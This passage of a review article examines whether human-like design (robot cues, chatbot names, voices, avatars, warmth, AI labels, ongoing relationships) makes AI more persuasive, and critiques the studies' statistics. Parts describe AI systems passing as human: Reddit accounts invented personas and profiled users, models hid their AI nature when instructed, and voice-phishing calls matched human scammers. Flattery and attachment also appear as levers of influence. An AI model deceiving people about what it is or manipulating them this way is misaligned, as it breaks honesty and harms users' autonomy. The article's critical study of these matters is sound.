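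Customers responded to the robot as a social actor, but this did not help the seller, because people distrust some social actors. Suspicion may matter less when the robot is not selling anything, as in the wrist exercise, where participants also had little to lose by taking part. About half of those asked thought Pepper's friendliness was not very genuine or not genuine at all, yet the friendly versions got people to exercise more.

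Pressure can also provoke reactance, an urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom. The evidence on whether human-like cues increase it is mixed. One experiment in the 2022 review found more reactance to a more human-like robot, while another, by the same research group, found that social cues reduced reactance to a robot that used bossy language.

### Small groups, short meetings and trivial tasks

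The typical robot experiment is very small. The median sample in the uncanny valley analysis was 21 people, and the analysis cites a warning that 20 people per group are too few to reliably detect that men weigh more than women. With groups of 20, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If a cue's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it at least threefold. Researchers would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The large gain in the wrist exercise may therefore shrink in a bigger experiment, and many reports of "no effect" are weak evidence that the cue does nothing.

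The tasks also differ greatly from most decisions that an operator might want to influence. In the 2022 review, 64% of the research used artificial tasks, such as making a drink for an alien. In a game, people have little reason to resist a robot's suggestion and often have no knowledge to judge it by. Human-like cues may therefore have more influence in these tasks than they would over a vote or a large purchase. The robot experiments also do not directly contradict the studies in which chatbots changed political opinions mainly through information, because people need few facts to decide something like whether to turn their wrist ten more times.

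Most people in these experiments had also just met the robot, and a new talking machine attracts attention that a familiar one may not. Of the 18 laboratory studies in the review by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 14 involved a single session, as did 11 of the 20 field studies. But in a six-week trial that Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal reported in 2008, people trying to lose weight kept recording their diet and exercise for nearly twice as long with a robot as with a computer or a paper log. In the longest health study in the 2026 review, a robot took part in 119 rehabilitation sessions over three to six months. Both studies suggest that a robot can remain useful after the novelty fades, but they do not show which of its features kept people interested.

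Many of these robots also had little or no ability to hold a conversation. In most of the laboratory studies in the 2022 review, a hidden person controlled the robot. This method, known as "Wizard of Oz", makes it easier to change a cue while keeping the message the same, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a robot that used a language model to answer their objections. The 2026 experiment with Charlie by Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues used generative AI, but participants saw the robot only on video, so it could not show what a robot's physical presence adds to a language model's words.

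## Do names, faces, voices and warmth make chatbots more persuasive?

Chatbots lack physical presence, which seems to be one of a robot's main advantages, but designers can give them a name, a photograph, a friendly manner, a voice or an animated face. Chatbot experiments cost less than robot experiments, so researchers can recruit hundreds or thousands of people.

### Better ratings for the chatbot

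Much of this research measures what people think of the chatbot. Qin et al. (2025) combined 25 studies of cues such as empathy, small talk and humour in conversational agents used in health care. Users rated agents with these cues about 0.45 standard deviations higher than agents without them. But few of the studies measured health outcomes, so the cues' effect on those is much less certain.

In Reani and colleagues' experiment with a financial adviser chatbot, people who saw the chatbot as more human tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more saw its advice as less risky. But among people who knew a lot about finance, those who saw the chatbot as more human thought its advice was riskier. The analysis relied on how human the chatbot seemed to each person, which the researchers could not assign at random. Some people may be more inclined both to trust chatbots and to see them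 as human.

### Human-likeness and trust across countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied 3,500 people in ten countries. In their first study, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, and 68% found it somewhat or completely human-like. When asked what had made it seem human or not, about 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well it understood their perspective, and 22.5% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, consciousness or a soul.

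The second study was the experiment with 2,400 people in six of the countries. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the chatbot with a human name and casual tone scored 0.20 points higher than the plainest version. Warmth alone raised the score by 0.18 points, and both together raised it by 0.39, so the effects seem to add up.

People sent about 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the most human-like chatbot, but in the trust game they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to it as to the plainest one. They also rated it no more competent or intelligent, which may explain why they didn't trust it more. The experiment did not measure persuasion.

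The effects may differ between countries in ways the averages don't show. In Brazil, human-like design made people say they trusted AI more, saw it more as a friend and were more likely to use it again. In Japan, the version with the name and casual tone but no extra warmth had the opposite effect on all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users are familiar with human-like machines, so they may expect more of them and notice inauthentic behaviour more easily.

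These national differences are much less certain than the overall result for trust. Each version had only about 100 users per country. Six outcomes, three human-like versions and six countries make 108 comparisons. If the cues had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be statistically significant by chance. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

Ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness also differed between countries before researchers changed its design. In the first study, the same chatbot's average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Part of this gap may reflect differences in how people in each country use rating scales.

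### Names and photographs beside advice

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) comes closer to testing influence, because its participants received advice before deciding. The tasks concerned income, criminal reoffending and dating, and three AI advisers gave opinions on each case. In one version, each adviser had a human name, a photograph of a real face and a conversational style. People's decisions were about as accurate with these advisers as with plain ones.

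However, accuracy measures influence only indirectly. Someone who follows advice more often will do better when the advice is right and worse when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy may barely change. The human-like version also had only about 30 participants per task, too few to detect a small effect.

A cue's effect can also depend on which other cues accompany it. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* reports that nonverbal cues lower perceived humanness on their own but raise it when the chatbot also has verbal cues or a human identity. A typing delay or an emoji may seem natural from a chatbot named "Alex" that makes small talk, but odd from one that otherwise behaves like a search box. Testing cues one at a time therefore may not predict how a complete design will work.

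### Praise and emoji

The clearest test of a friendly tone found that it could make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They answered both questions again after talking to an assistant, built on GPT-5.4, that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

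The researchers wrote the counterarguments in advance, so every version of the assistant made the same case. The warm version praised the user's questions and added emoji. Another version used the user's job, studies or hobbies to explain the arguments, a technique the researchers call contextualisation. A fourth version did both.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Share of those who first approved the budget who then rejected it |
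|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general explanations | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, explanations based on the user's background | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, general explanations | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, explanations based on the user's background | 8.2 | 56% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, adding warmth to the plainest assistant reduced its effect on confidence by 7.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 14.3. Basing explanations on the user's background reduced the effect by 7.6 points. When the assistant already used the user's background, adding warmth seemed to increase the effect by 4.0 points, but this increase was not statistically significant. Averaged over both kinds of explanation, warmth reduced the effect by 1.9 points, with an interval from a 6.5-point reduction to a 2.8-point increase. These results therefore do not support a general rule that warmth makes chatbots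 less persuasive.

Yazan and colleagues suggest reasons why each cue, on its own, might make a chatbot less persuasive. Emoji may make an adviser on flood risk seem less competent, and praise may make the attempt to persuade obvious. References to someone's hobbies may distract from the arguments. These references also lengthened the average answer from about 98 words to 119 without adding anything about the budget. Extra length cannot explain why warmth reduced persuasion, because the warm answers were no longer than the neutral ones.

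The tone had no detectable effect on decisions. In every group, more than half of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Every assistant argued against the experts, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have changed their minds anyway, but warmth was not necessary for a large shift.

The warmth in this experiment was also superficial. The warm version of the assistant did not listen more attentively or respond to people's worries. People rated its warmth at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, but they already rated the neutral version as slightly warm, at 4.2. A cold or rude assistant might have done worse than either.

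### Personality and small talk

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's personality. They had 360 people from the EU and the UK spend three minutes with "Alex", which collected donations for an invented wildlife charity. Alex was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional, which made eight personalities. Each person then received a virtual €10 and decided how much to give.

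Donations did not differ significantly among the eight personalities. People gave slightly more to the pessimistic versions, even though they trusted those versions less and thought them less competent. This difference in donations was of borderline statistical significance.

This result suggests that trust in a chatbot does not reliably predict how persuasive it is. Across all participants, each extra point of trust was associated with about €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with about €0.92 more. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. If those relationships were causal and pessimism affected donations in no other way, the pessimistic versions would have raised about €0.55 less per person. One explanation is that people already inclined to give also judged the chatbot more favourably. Another is that pessimism made the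 animals' need seem more urgent, which outweighed the loss of trust.

Changing Alex's personality in this experiment also changed the message. The pessimistic Alex talked about loss and death, while the optimistic one told success stories. The rational version used statistics, the emotional one used personal stories, and all versions could invent details. A difference in donations could therefore have come from what Alex said about the animals. The test of authority was weaker still, because only 59% of people in a separate check correctly identified whether Alex was authoritative or submissive.

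In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment on eating habits, too, people's opinion of the persuader did not fully reflect its effect on them. When the second agent, Yuu, agreed with the persuader, people's attitudes changed more if they had first had a friendly chat with Yuu. But the chat did not significantly raise their ratings of how persuasive the persuader was.

### Human-like and machine-like voices

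*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, November 2026) compared two voices for an AI that helps people work out what illness they may have. The 81 participants read eight descriptions of symptoms in German. For each one, they chose among three diagnoses, heard the AI recommend a diagnosis, and then chose again. One voice was expressive, with audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm". The other was flat, slightly slower and lower in pitch. Participants heard both voices and rated them as clearly different. The wording of any given recommendation was the same in both voices, apart from the hesitations.

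When the AI contradicted them, people changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. The researchers found no significant difference between the voices in how often people changed their minds, how confident they were or how long they took to decide.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect, such as the human-like voice changing several more decisions in every hundred. The AI contradicted people in 324 trials, 162 with each voice. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the voices would be about ±11 percentage points. Also, most participants were acquaintances of the researchers or people in their wider networks, and the illnesses were not their own.

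Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a survey which found that people generally like human-like voices more and often trust them more, but that studies disagree about whether such voices are more persuasive. They also cite an experiment by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice affected people's choices even though the options stayed the same.

### Male and female voices

In *The Sound of Persuasion*, the largest voice experiment discussed here, about 4,300 people talked by phone with a lifelike AI that tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers randomly gave the AI a male or female voice but kept its instructions the same. This let them separate the effect of how a voice sounds from the effect of how men and women tend to argue, which is difficult with human speakers.

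Overall, the male and female voices were about equally persuasive. Roughly 2,000 people heard each voice, which gave the experiment a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.1 standard deviations. But female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not.

This finding supports part of the theory that people respond socially to machines, because it suggests that listeners applied a human stereotype to an AI. It does not show that sounding human makes an AI more persuasive, since both voices sounded human. Testing that would require a third group who heard the same arguments in a plainly mechanical voice.

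If the effect of a voice depends on the message, there may be no single best voice for persuasion. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that companies need to match the voice to the social situation rather than look for one that everyone prefers. An operator could assign different voices to different messages without changing the arguments.

### Familiar voices and scam calls

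An operator could also match the voice to the listener. The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* describes how the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun studied timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch, tone and volume. Hyun used machine learning to analyse more than 7,000 investment pitches on the television programme *Shark Tank* and more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Investors were more likely to fund people who sounded like them, and Kickstarter campaigns did better when the speaker's voice was close to the average voice of the target audience.

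People with similar voices may also share an age, sex or accent, which could explain part of these results. Hyun therefore ran four experiments in which people listened to advertisements, and the more similar voices were again more persuasive. The listeners were not talking to a chatbot, and a similar voice may lose some of its appeal in a long conversation or when people know that a machine is imitating them. Still, cloning a voice now takes only a few seconds of audio, so a voice assistant could get enough from a user's first request.

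Imitating how a user talks can also backfire. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Basoah and colleagues in which people relied less on language models that used their own social group's way of speaking (their sociolect). Copying a user's word choice may seem like mockery or an attempt to win favour, while a similar vocal timbre is harder to notice.

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 American adults listen to recordings of scam calls or read transcripts of them. According to their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the best predictor of whether people would comply was how persuasive they found the caller, regardless of whether they thought it was a human or an AI. This suggests that seeming human was not essential. But people already inclined to comply may have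 called the caller persuasive for that reason, and "persuasive" could describe the voice, the story or both.

### Talking avatars

The strongest evidence that human-like design can make chatbots more persuasive comes from *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, October 2026), an experiment on environmental choices. It randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke with a different animated avatar: an ordinary woman, the actress Emma Watson, the activist Greta Thunberg or a beluga whale. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. All six groups chose between pairs of products on a screen at the start and again at the end.

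All four avatars led people to choose more sustainable products than the text chatbot did. The most useful comparison is between the avatar of an ordinary woman and the text chatbot, because both had an unnamed, neutral persona, similar instructions and the same set of facts. But the avatar also had a face and a synthetic voice and let users speak instead of type, and any of these differences could have produced the effect. People may also have said and heard more in a spoken conversation, so the amount of information could have differed too.

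The text chatbot was also a weak baseline. The avatars had almost the same advantage over it as over no conversation at all, which implies that the chatbot barely affected people's choices. Text chatbots were much more persuasive in the political experiments, where they could fill their replies with facts. Here, the instructions allowed every version to give figures only when users asked for them, apart from one comparison with refillable packaging. An avatar might add much less to a chatbot that could use facts freely.

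The four avatars did not differ significantly in their effect on product choices, so fame and human appearance made no clear difference. People were about as responsive to a whale as to a woman. The whale still had plenty of human-like cues, since it spoke in the first person about its home and family, but the result suggests that designers may gain little by making a face look more human.

The whale was also the only avatar that clearly improved environmental attitudes immediately after the conversation, compared with no conversation. It had the most lasting effect as well. When 287 people returned about two months later, those in the whale group were still choosing more sustainable products than the group with no conversation. But some had talked to the whale again in the meantime, and half of the original participants did not return. In direct comparisons, the whale was not clearly better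 than the other avatars. All the product choices were hypothetical, so the experiment does not show whether anyone changed what they bought.

### The same persuader in text, voice and video

*Future You* (2025) compared three versions of an AI simulation of people's older selves, which helps separate the effect of a voice from that of a face. People talked to the simulation by text, by voice or with an avatar. The three versions did not differ significantly in persuasion, trust or engagement. On average, people rated the text version most realistic and the avatar least, though the differences were small.

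That experiment had only 92 participants, or about 23 per group, including a control group. A difference between two groups had to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the result is compatible with a moderate benefit from an avatar and does not contradict the experiment on environmental choices. The studies that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found a small advantage of video over text, but they used political messages that viewers could not reply to.

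### Measured, undetected and untested effects

The evidence on people's beliefs and decisions is much thinner than the evidence on how they rate chatbots.

| Cue | Effect on beliefs or decisions | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Talking avatar | More sustainable choices than with a text chatbot | Face, voice and speaking aloud changed together |
| Praise and emoji | Smaller shift in confidence when explanations were general; no detectable effect on decisions | One experiment on an invented problem |
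| Personality | No significant effect on donations | The content of the appeal also changed |
| Human-like instead of machine-like voice | No detectable effect on chosen diagnoses | An effect of several percentage points is possible |
| Female instead of male voice | No overall effect; a disadvantage for some political positions | Both voices sounded human |
| Voice similar to the listener's | More persuasive in advertisements | Not a test of conversation with a chatbot |
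| Names, photographs and conversational style together | No detectable effect on the accuracy of decisions | Small groups and an indirect measure |
| Slower, shorter replies | Seemed more human but persuaded less | Speed, length and information changed together |

None of these experiments changed only a chatbot's name or only its face and then measured persuasion. The cross-country comparison measured trust and engagement rather than persuasion, so we also don't know whether a cue that persuades people in Brazil would put off people in Japan. Researchers still need to test deeper forms of warmth, such as attentive listening, while keeping the arguments the same.

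Most of the experiments were also too small to detect a cue effect of one or two points on a 100-point scale.

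## Does it matter whether people know they are talking to a machine?

Researchers can test one part of human-likeness by changing only who people think wrote a message. If an AI persuades people because it resembles a person, it should persuade them more when they believe it is one. People feel pressure to return favours and worry about what others think of them, and both feelings should be stronger with a person than with a program.

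An AI could also plausibly be more persuasive when people recognise it as an AI. People may defend an opinion in front of another person because backing down is embarrassing, and they have less reason to do so in front of a machine. They may also assume that a machine is neutral. Those who attribute persuasion to the information in a message expect it to make little difference whether people know they are talking to an AI.

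### Arguing back

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino and a co-author told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite of each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

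In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said it could not genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino proposes that people therefore see little point in arguing with an AI, and that they become more open to its view when they stop defending their own. If this is right, an AI that sometimes conceded a point might provoke more argument and persuade less.

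Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, people's beliefs about their partner probably caused both differences. It is less clear that arguing less made people easier to persuade, since someone who finds a reply convincing also has less to argue about. An experiment could test this by asking a random half of participants to object to every reply. Most people also have little at stake in choosing when to exercise. Tomaino reports the direction of the difference but not its size.

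Other studies have had similar results. Stanford University (2025) reports that Tormala and Lu found people more receptive to messages against their own position when told that the messages came from AI. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view. But participants formed those beliefs themselves, and some may have decided that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so good.

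### The opposite result with health conspiracies

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, also expected an AI label to help, but found the reverse. They recruited people in the US and UK with negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and asked each to describe a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the theory for three rounds. The researchers told one group that they were talking to an AI, and another that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make the human partner believable, they added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. A control group chatted with the AI about the fire service.

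Compared with the control group, people's confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.9 points on a 100-point scale when they thought they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a person, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). Those who thought they were talking to a person also saw their conversation partner as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom. The AI and person groups did not differ significantly in how much counterarguing they reported.

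However, Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the group told they were talking to a human. Those people may have been harder to persuade in general, and the AI group had no similar filter. If the 87 had changed their minds no more than the control group did, including them would have cut the advantage of the human label from 5.9 points to about 1.4. The human label also presented the partner as a trainee practising difficult conversations, who may seem more neutral than most people who argue about vaccines.

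*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found no significant difference in the chatbot's effect when it was introduced as an "expert" instead of an AI. The researchers did not say the expert was human, but afterwards 45% of the expert group used language showing they thought they had talked to a person, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

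Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become more wary of AI since then, and that they care more about who is speaking when the topic is their health. No one has tested either explanation. The experiments also compared AI with different kinds of people. Participants were told the human was a fellow participant in Tomaino's experiment, a trainee or journalist in Ballot and colleagues', and an expert in the third. People might find a speaker labeled as AI more persuasive than a stranger with no special knowledge, but about as persuasive as an expert.

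### Labels on written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested how authorship labels affect the persuasiveness of written arguments in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

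On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.0 point less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label (confidence interval −2.9 to 0.8), and 0.1 points more than among those who saw no label (−1.7 to 2.0). About nine in ten people believed the label they saw, so disbelief cannot explain the lack of a clear difference between the groups.

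Other experiments have found that AI labels do harm a message, although some measured people's opinion of the message rather than its effect on them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author than when it named a human. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites work in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

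### What a null result shows

Gallegos and colleagues found no significant difference between messages with an AI label and unlabelled ones, but the label could still have had some effect. Their confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 18% in a message's effect to an increase of about 20%, which rules out the label halving the effect.

An average close to zero can also hide differences between people. Older participants responded about 3 points less to a message when it was labeled as AI than when it was labeled as human. Gallegos and colleagues found no such difference by party, education, knowledge of the topic or experience with AI.

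The analysis of the conspiracy experiment with the "expert" label used a Bayes factor to compare how well two statistical models predicted the data. It favoured the model without the label or the chatbot's tone by more than 500,000 to 1. But the other model included the label, the tone and all their combinations with the type of belief, and unneeded terms count against a model in this comparison. The figure is therefore weaker evidence against a small effect of the label alone. Esther Boissin, who led the experiment, told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result "does not mean that source effects never matter".

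The type of message also limits these results, because Gallegos and colleagues used messages based on evidence and expert endorsement. They expect AI labels to reduce persuasion more when messages sound more personal. A statistic about drug prices is equally relevant whoever quotes it, but a story about the writer's own illness is worth much less if the writer is a machine.

Studies that found no detectable effect of AI labels on persuasion also fit Reeves and Nass's theory that people respond socially to a machine even when they know it is a machine. These results count against the narrower claim that AI persuades people mainly because they mistake it for a person.

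### Passing as human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test with students and people recruited online. They told some models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and others to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

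| AI system | Chosen as the human after 5 minutes | Chosen as the human after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, the 1966 program | 23% | 17% |

A system that nobody could distinguish from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored higher, so interrogators judged it to be the human, over the real person, most of the time. People who used chatbots often or knew more about language models were no better at spotting the machine.

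A test in Finnish had a similar result, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. According to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, their true accuracy could be well above or below chance.

Interrogators in these tests know that one of their partners is a machine, while people online usually have less reason to suspect one. But an operator who wants an AI to pass as human may have to make it less persuasive. Jones and Bergen's interrogators often judged by style, and a lack of knowledge was one of the better signs that a partner was human. The AI that out-argued elite debaters lost its advantage when researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies.

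### Asking an AI what it is

People who suspect they are talking to a machine can ask, but they may not get an honest answer. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), surveyed 503 people in the UK and found that 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. It also gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say to find out. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about whether the partner was an AI. Others were personal questions, such as whether the partner was married, or requests for a video call. People were less direct in dating scenarios, where the question could offend a real match.

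The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models had no instructions about whether to reveal that they were AI. The share of answers that clearly revealed this ranged from 8% to 92%, depending on the model. For six speech models, the range was 10% to 57%. The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did.

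An operator can also tell a model to hide that it is an AI. According to AISI's *RealityTest* summary, when researchers added the single sentence "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the models that had been most open about being AI, those models disclosed it only 3% to 27% of the time.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling them they were talking to a machine. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to a comment that changes or significantly challenges their view. The Decoder reports that the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

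The accounts pretended to be people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate AI read users' earlier posts to infer their age, race, gender, location and politics, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The researchers hoped these details would make the comments more persuasive.

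The researchers' draft paper claimed that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*. This comparison is weaker than one from a randomised experiment, because ordinary members choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. The forum also attracts people who are willing to reconsider their views, and a delta, which members award to comments that change their view, does not show that the new opinion lasted. None of the accounts disclosed that an AI wrote the comments, so the experiment cannot show whether posing as human helped.

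It does show how a false identity could persuade people in a way the label experiments did not test. When a commenter claims to have survived an assault, readers may treat the claimed experience as evidence, but an AI could not offer that evidence if it disclosed that it was an AI.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had also harmed the forum, because members might no longer trust that they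 were debating people.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the experiment, saying the subject was important enough to justify it, disclosure would have made the study impossible, and the forum's users had asked for counterarguments. But people who ask strangers to challenge their views have not agreed to invented testimony or to an AI profiling them. The researchers also said they had checked every comment for harm, yet The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

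The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but declined to block publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers abandoned the study. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on users who had not consented. That method deceives no one, but it cannot show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

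### Two reasons for disclosure

One reason to tell people they are talking to an AI is to make it less persuasive, but the evidence that this works is poor. Labels on policy messages had little effect, and in Tomaino's studies people who knew about the AI were easier to persuade. Telling people about an AI's aims has not worked reliably either. The chatbot in *Just the facts* weakened conspiracy beliefs about as well when people knew its goal. The warning that ChatGPT was politically biased did make it less persuasive, but that warning gave people a reason to distrust what ChatGPT told them, which the word "AI" alone may not do.

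The other reason for disclosure is that people have a right to know when they are talking to a machine. Someone may not want to confide in one, or to spend an evening trying to change its mind. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) add in *Disclosure by Design* that people who cannot tell a machine from a person are more exposed to fraud, and that constant uncertainty would erode trust in calls and messages generally. These reasons can justify disclosure laws even if labels never make anyone harder to persuade.

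Gausen and colleagues propose that a model should always say that it is an AI when someone asks directly, whatever role it is playing. Developers would build this into the model, because a company that deploys it can leave an AI label off its website. An AI companion could still answer "yes" to a user who asked whether it was their girlfriend, but not to one who asked whether it was human. The rule would let people enjoy role-play without interruption. It would help people less if they never think to ask, including those who already believe the AI is a person.

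## Do relationships with AI make people easier to influence?

Many people talk to the same chatbot day after day, but most experiments on AI persuasion last a few minutes and use a chatbot that participants have never talked to before. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants also had no history with the persuaders, call for tests of repeated conversations.

An operator could build trust first and use it later. If a chatbot praised its users, remembered their troubles and seemed fond of them, they might be receptive when it later recommended a product or a candidate. According to VentureBeat's *The power of persuasion*, researchers at Google DeepMind list flattery, mirroring and expressions of shared interest among the ways AI builds trust and rapport. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute lists the ability to create addictive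 relationships alongside deception and persuasion.

For relationships with AI to make people easier to influence, human-like behaviour has to make people attached to the AI, that attachment has to make them trust or depend on it, and that trust or dependence has to make them easier to persuade. Researchers have good evidence of attachment, some evidence about trust and very little about persuasion.

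### Four weeks with a friendly or distant AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of whether human-like behaviour creates attachment. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the model, with about 400 people per version. The friendliest versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The most distant ones were cold and formal.

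All five versions were the same model, Llama 3.1, with one internal adjustment. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it produces a reply. The researchers calculated another such list, called a steering vector, from thousands of examples of friendly and distant replies. Adding it to the model's own numbers makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. Adding half as much has a milder effect, so the researchers could control how friendly the model was. In simulated conversations at strong settings, the steered model also kept its manner when users asked it to change, whereas models given only written instructions often changed theirs.

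Half the participants talked with an AI about their emotions and personal lives, and half debated British policy with it. Half also used a version of the AI that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

| Rating on a 0–100 scale | Friendly versions compared with distant ones |
|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
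| Connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Relied on the AI or wanted its help between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not statistically significant) |

People found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People's sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the friendly versions. Most of that rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt less and less understood by the AI.

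Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a distant one. But they classified people only by whether each feeling rose or fell, so someone could be counted after a slight rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking.

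Both appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness, and people liked the most effusive version less. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily friendlier. The typical 2025 model was closest to the dose that produced the most attachment in the trial.

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing. Across all versions, 44% chose to say goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately friendly versions but was also elevated for the most distant one, so friendly and distant versions did not differ significantly overall. The result is therefore better evidence that people get attached to a chatbot they use every day than that friendliness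 causes the attachment.

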